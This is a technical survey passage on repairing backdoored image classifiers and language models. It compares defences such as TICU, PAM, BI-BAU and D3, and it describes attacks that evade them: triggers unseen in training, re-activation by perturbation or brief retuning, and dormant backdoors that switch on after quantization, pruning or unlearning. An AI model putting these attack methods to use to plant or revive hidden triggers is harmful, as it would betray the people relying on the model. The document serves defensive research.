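The tests covered 45 combinations of five models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger. The main measure was the difference between the repaired model's accuracy on triggered texts and that of a model trained only on clean data. TICU had a smaller difference than the best competing method in 30 of the 45 combinations.

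Attack success rate alone can be misleading. After repair with a competing method, a film-review classifier based on Llama-2 assigned only 5.96% of the other class's reviews to the target class when they were rewritten with a rare sentence structure. However, its accuracy on restructured reviews from both classes was 66.89%. If the two classes were equally common, it must have misclassified about 60% of the restructured reviews that belonged to the target class. With TICU, accuracy on restructured reviews was 79.35%, close to the clean model's 78.99%. TICU failed on a Mistral model for news articles, where accuracy on restructured texts was 46.80%, compared with 78.50% for the clean model.

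### Data, timing and cost

The methods suit defenders in different situations, and their scores come from tests too different to rank.

| Method | Data needed | When it applies | Reported training | Triggers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite adversarial training | The poisoned training set | During training | 100 passes, with new perturbations throughout | Patches, Blend, WaNet |
| Latent adversarial training | Clean data | After training | One pass over ImageNet for the image model | Patches, existing image features, keywords |
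| Latent training with a harmful target | Harmless and harmful responses | After training | Under 12 hours on one GPU | Five keywords |
| MB-Defense | The training set and 128 clean examples | During and after instruction tuning | 5–8 hours of tuning, then under an hour, on four A100 GPUs | Tokens, sentences, a phrase, sentence structure, writing style |
| TICU | Suspected poisoned texts and clean texts | After training | Ten passes over the clean texts | Tokens, phrases, sentence structure |

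DECK, by comparison, needs a finished model and 5% of the clean data, but it has been tested on colour filters and the sunrise style, which none of these experiments covers. A filter can shift colours far beyond composite training's limit of two brightness levels. Composite training might still stop such a filter, since it stops patches and faint patterns that exceed its pixel limit.

The type of distortion matters even without a trigger search. Gao and colleagues compared adversarial distortions with random ones at almost the same clean accuracy, about 84%. The checkerboard trigger succeeded 3.03% of the time after adversarial distortion and 44.98% after random distortion. Searching for changes that fool the current model is clearly useful, even if they look nothing like a trigger. None of these studies ran a generator such as DECK's on the same backdoored models, so it is unclear how much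 more a defender gains by making the changes resemble a trigger.

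## Tests of unseen, dormant and returning backdoors

Most of the repair results so far give only the attack success rate for the attacker's original trigger. The backdoor may remain even when this rate is low. The model may still respond to related triggers, or the backdoor may return after a little more training or start working only once someone compresses the model.

### Triggers that never appeared in training

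Lilith, an attack by Feng and colleagues, activates a backdoor with triggers that were absent from training. These triggers are variations on the original within a limited range. The attacker chooses them with a substitute model, without seeing the victim's model or the rest of its training data.

A short calculation explains why this can work. Images that carry the training trigger have features that cluster around a centre, where the target class leads the next class by a score of $\gamma$. Suppose no class score changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. The lead then shrinks by at most $2L$ per unit, because the target's score can fall while another rises. A new trigger therefore works on every image whose features lie within a distance

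$$r<\frac{\gamma}{2L}$$

of that centre. With a lead of 6 and $L=1$, for example, any trigger that keeps the features within 3 units will work, whatever it looks like. Feng and colleagues do not estimate $L$, so their experiments support the general idea and not the formula itself.

The tests covered 75 combinations of five image datasets, five model architectures and three poisoning rates. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the new triggers' average success rate ranged from 92.9% to 99.9%, at most 3.5 percentage points below the training trigger's. With 0.5% poisoned, the average never fell below 90%.

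One comparison, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, varied how the attacker picks the new triggers:

| Triggers used after training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| The training trigger | 99.5% |
| Variants from a generator trained to match its features | 97.1% |
| Random variants from the limited range | 75.0% |
| Random variants, keeping only those with similar features | 93.5% |
| Evenly spread variants from the limited range | 91.4% |
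| Variants from outside the range | 10.1% |

The last row probably shows no effect if the test included images of the target class, although the paper's definition leaves them out. Feng and colleagues conclude that similar features are what matters. The evenly spread variants fit this conclusion less neatly, because they did almost as well without any check of their features.

The triggers that worked all stay near the training trigger in the model's features, so a defender who trains on generated triggers covering this region should weaken all of them, much as MESA's patches cover more than the attacker's own patch. But a narrow set of generated triggers might remove the backdoor from only part of the region, and a test with the original trigger would not reveal what remains.

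The experiments do not include a repair that generates triggers. Three recent detectors did little better than chance. Defences that clean each input stopped less of the attack than those that change the model's features, but the latter often reduced accuracy more. FST, one of the more effective defences, resets the model's final layer and fine-tunes the model while pushing that layer's weights away from their old values.

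### Measuring what remains after a repair

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared the inside of repaired models with that of the backdoored originals. They first find the neurons in the backdoored model that respond most to the trigger. They then measure how similar the activations of these neurons are in different models when the input carries the trigger. Let $S_R$ be the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models in one layer, and $S_C$ the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" is the average over $N$ layers of the repaired model's position between the two:

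$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{layers}}\frac{S_R-S_C}{1-S_C}$$

The coefficient is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored model. A layer with $S_R=0.8$ and $S_C=0.2$ contributes 0.75. Many repaired models had a high coefficient even though their attack success rate was close to zero. FST's coefficient was especially high.

The coefficient may overstate how much of the backdoor is left, because a repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights and inherits many features unrelated to the trigger, which a separately trained clean model does not. Computing the coefficient also requires the attacker's trigger and a clean model, so researchers can use it, but a defender could not use it on a downloaded classifier.

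Zhu, Liang and Wu then tried to reactivate the backdoors by adding the same faint change to the original trigger in every image. They tested six defences: Neural Cleanse, NAD, I-BAU, FST, FT-SAM (fine-tuning that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly) and SAU (training on adversarial examples that fool both the backdoored model and the one under repair). Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success after repair was 17.0%. With the altered triggers, it rose to 93.9% when the attacker could see the model's weights and to 59.9% when the attacker could only query the model. For two defences of CLIP models, average attack success rose from 56.8% to 92.1% and from 26.8% to 80.5% when the attacker could see the weights.

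The CIFAR-10 figures are much less striking after the control experiment, in which the same procedure reached 85.0% and 57.0% on clean models. Most of the effect there probably comes from an ordinary universal perturbation, not a leftover backdoor. Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, provides better evidence. The procedure succeeded 71.0% of the time on repaired models and 39.8% on clean ones. With queries only, the rates were 40.8% and 14.0%.

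### Retraining brings backdoors back

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a test with a cleaner control. They briefly fine-tuned repaired models on 1,000 images, at most ten of which carried the trigger and the wrong label. They kept this number small so that a clean model would not learn the backdoor from scratch. If a repaired model does learn it, part of the original backdoor must have survived the repair.

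The table gives averages for four attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18: a patch, Blend, the label-consistent attack, and the attack that hides a short string in the image as faint noise.

| Model | Attack success after repair | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with the attacker's exact trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
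| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 4.6% |

BTI-DBF, which trains on generated triggers, performs almost the same on the ordinary test as training on the real trigger, but retuning separates the two methods completely. A repair therefore seems to be less durable when the triggers used in training match the attacker's poorly, even if the attack success rate is low at first.

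Retuning requires an attacker who can influence the repaired model's later training, for instance by contributing data when a user adapts the model. Min and colleagues also developed an attack that works through the input alone. Their first version also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty to discourage this. The final version raised attack success on repaired models by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean ones. Its average success rate fell to 32.1% when the attacker had prepared for a different defence from the one in use.

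To explain the retuning results, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of its backdoored original. After repair with the exact trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until the original made up more than 80% of the mixture. The other repairs had left the models too close to their backdoored originals, with attack success above 20% once the original made up more than roughly half of the mixture.

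Their remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), trains on BTI-DBF's generated images with correct labels, along with clean images. But it calculates the loss for a model that has taken a step of length $s$ back towards the backdoored weights $W_0$:

$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f\Big(W+s\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|};\,x\Big),\,y\right)\right]$$

The current weights $W$ must therefore move far enough that the model classifies the generated images correctly even after the step back. PAM lowered clean accuracy by about two points. On CIFAR-10 the researchers used a step of 0.9 for two of the attacks and 0.5 for the other two, but a defender who doesn't know the attack could not match the step to it. They suggest choosing the step by watching clean accuracy, and report that results change little for steps above 0.3.

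### Follow-up tests in 2025 and 2026

PAM did worse in an independent test by Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026). *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* tested it against ten attacks, also using a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Average attack success after retuning was 45.2% for PAM and 68.3% for BTI-DBF. PAM failed against the reflection attack (82.5% attack success), SIG (69.6%) and Narcissus (72.7%).

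The paper attributes PAM's failures to BTI-DBF's generator, which has trouble when the trigger's features overlap with those of clean images. That is plausible for these three attacks, but it does not explain why a simple patch's attack success returned to 58.1% when Min and colleagues had measured 3.9%. The BTI-DBF results are also inconsistent, with Blend's attack success before retuning listed as 5.6% in one table and 82.6% in another. The exact averages are therefore somewhat uncertain.

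Even repairs made with the exact trigger did not always last. After retuning, the repaired models averaged 10.0%, nearly all of it from the reflection attack (70.8%) and the hidden-string attack (26.1%).

The study's own method, BI-BAU, averaged 12.5%. It searches for perturbations that match the backdoor's features but preserve the main content of each image, then trains on the perturbed images with correct labels. It also moves the weights in directions that should affect the backdoor more than the ordinary task. BI-BAU lowered clean accuracy by about six points, from 90.3% to 84.2%. On a vision transformer, the same version of BI-BAU let a patch backdoor return to 55.0%.

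Repairs based on pruning have done no better. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that when its own method was given a re-activation test, attack success stayed below 50% in only half of the cases. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that 50 poisoned samples were enough to restore high attack success after pruning in models that process both images and text. Attack success returned more slowly after the paper's own repair.

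The clearest recent example involves language-model adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a model to a task. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reduced a backdoor's success rate to 0%, but training the repaired model for one pass on five poisoned examples raised it to 100%. The same training left a model with a clean adapter at 0%.

### Backdoors that are not active yet

Some backdoors are inactive in the model the defender receives and start to work after the user quantizes it (stores its weights with fewer bits) or prunes it (removes some of its weights). *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor that appears after machine unlearning, a procedure meant to remove the influence of chosen training examples.

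If $f$ is the original model, $f_c$ the compressed one and $\tau$ the trigger, then for an image $x$ of class $y$

$$f(\tau(x))=y,\qquad f_c(\tau(x))=y_t$$

Trigger inversion on the original model therefore has no planted trigger to find. If the model gives the target class a probability of 1% on a triggered image, the search loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and the search moves on to a trigger with a lower loss. Any trigger it finds is a natural backdoor. In one tested model, the planted trigger's success rate was 0.40% before pruning and 99.99% after half the weights were removed.

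A user could run the search after compressing the model, because the backdoor then behaves like any other. This doesn't help a publisher who wants to check a model before release and cannot know how each user will compress it.

### Widening the margin without a trigger

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, repair the original model without looking for a trigger. They first train a copy to get clean images wrong until its accuracy is close to guessing. The class that it then favours most is the suspected target $c$. The main loss term applies to clean images of all other classes:

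$$\max\big(0,\ z_c-\max_{j\ne c}z_j+m\big)$$

Here $z_j$ is the model's raw score for class $j$, and $m$ is the required margin, normally 3. If the suspected class scores 2 and the best other class scores 4, the penalty is 2 − 4 + 3 = 1. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches 3. A trigger, or a shift caused by compression, must then change the scores more to alter the prediction. Afterwards, the method removes the final-layer features whose weights for class $c$ changed most, and fine-tunes the model to recover its accuracy on that class.

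With very few clean images, this reduced average attack success on nine ordinary CIFAR-10 backdoors from 96.80% to 0.53%, while clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Attack success for the sunrise backdoor (DFST) was 0.70% afterwards. On ImageNet, average attack success across seven attacks fell from 94.18% to 0.68%.

The researchers also repaired three models with dormant backdoors, compressed them and then tested the triggers. Attack success averaged 0.72%, compared with 99.77% without the repair. For the pruned model in the example above, it was 1.54%. The new method's advantage over the older pruning method MNP is smaller than the paper suggests. Yang and colleagues list MNP as unable to handle dormant backdoors, but in their results it reduced average attack success to 2.14%, with about four points less accuracy.

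The size of the margin matters. In a harder test on a patch backdoor, with a low learning rate and less clean data, this loss term left attack success at 69.57% with a margin of 1 and 4.84% with a margin of 10. The main experiments do not test whether the backdoors return after training on poisoned images. The method searches for a single target class, so a model with several might need several rounds.

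### Moving the weights away

D3 is another repair that needs no trigger. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, noticed that ordinary fine-tuning often moves the weights in a useful direction but stops too early. When they continued along the same line beyond the fine-tuned weights, attack success fell sharply with little harm to clean accuracy. D3 therefore maximises the distance from the backdoored weights directly:

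$$\min_\theta\ -\|\theta_s-\theta_{0,s}\|+\lambda\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{clean}(\theta)-\varepsilon\big)$$

Here $\theta_s$ are the weights of the final layer and $\theta_{0,s}$ are their original values. The second term applies only if the loss on clean images exceeds $\varepsilon$, normally 0.1. D3 also keeps the overall size of $\theta_s$ fixed, because scaling the weights up would increase the distance but hardly change the predictions.

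On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the clean data, D3 left attack success at 1.31% or less for a patch, Blend, WaNet, the input-aware attack, the hidden-string attack and a smooth low-frequency trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning left Blend's success rate at 96.11%. Wei and colleagues also tested attackers who train the backdoor to withstand small changes to the weights. At the strongest setting, Blend succeeded 91.93% of the time after FT-SAM and 2.74% of the time after D3.

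These repairs may not survive retuning. The supplement to the 2025 conference version of *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* describes FST as a special case of D3. FST also concentrates on the final layer, and backdoors in models it had repaired returned to 93.9% in the test by Min and colleagues. A large distance in the final layer may leave the backdoor's features intact in earlier layers. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a retuning test.

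### Which tests generator-based repairs have faced

Of the repairs compared, only BTI-DBF and PAM use a trained trigger generator, and PAM borrows its generator from BTI-DBF. BTI-DBF failed the retuning test in both studies. PAM passed it for four attacks but failed it for several of the ten backdoors. When Zhu, Wei and colleagues used the input-only attack on the ten backdoors, attack success returned to 56.2% after BTI-DBF and 30.7% after PAM.

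Neither DECK nor MESA has been evaluated with these tests, although DECK was tested against an adaptive attack that its developers designed. DECK searches for new triggers as the classifier changes, which might make its repairs last longer. However, BTI-DBF also repeats its search, and its repairs still did not last.

No one has tested a generator-based repair against Lilith or a dormant backdoor. The closest evidence on dormant backdoors comes from I-BAU, which trains the model on perturbations shared by many images. In tests by Yang and colleagues, I-BAU reduced attack success to about 10% for the two backdoors that quantization activates, but only to 76.2% for the one that pruning activates. DECK's samples are more varied than I-BAU's, but they too come from searching the uncompressed model, where the attacker's trigger has no effect.
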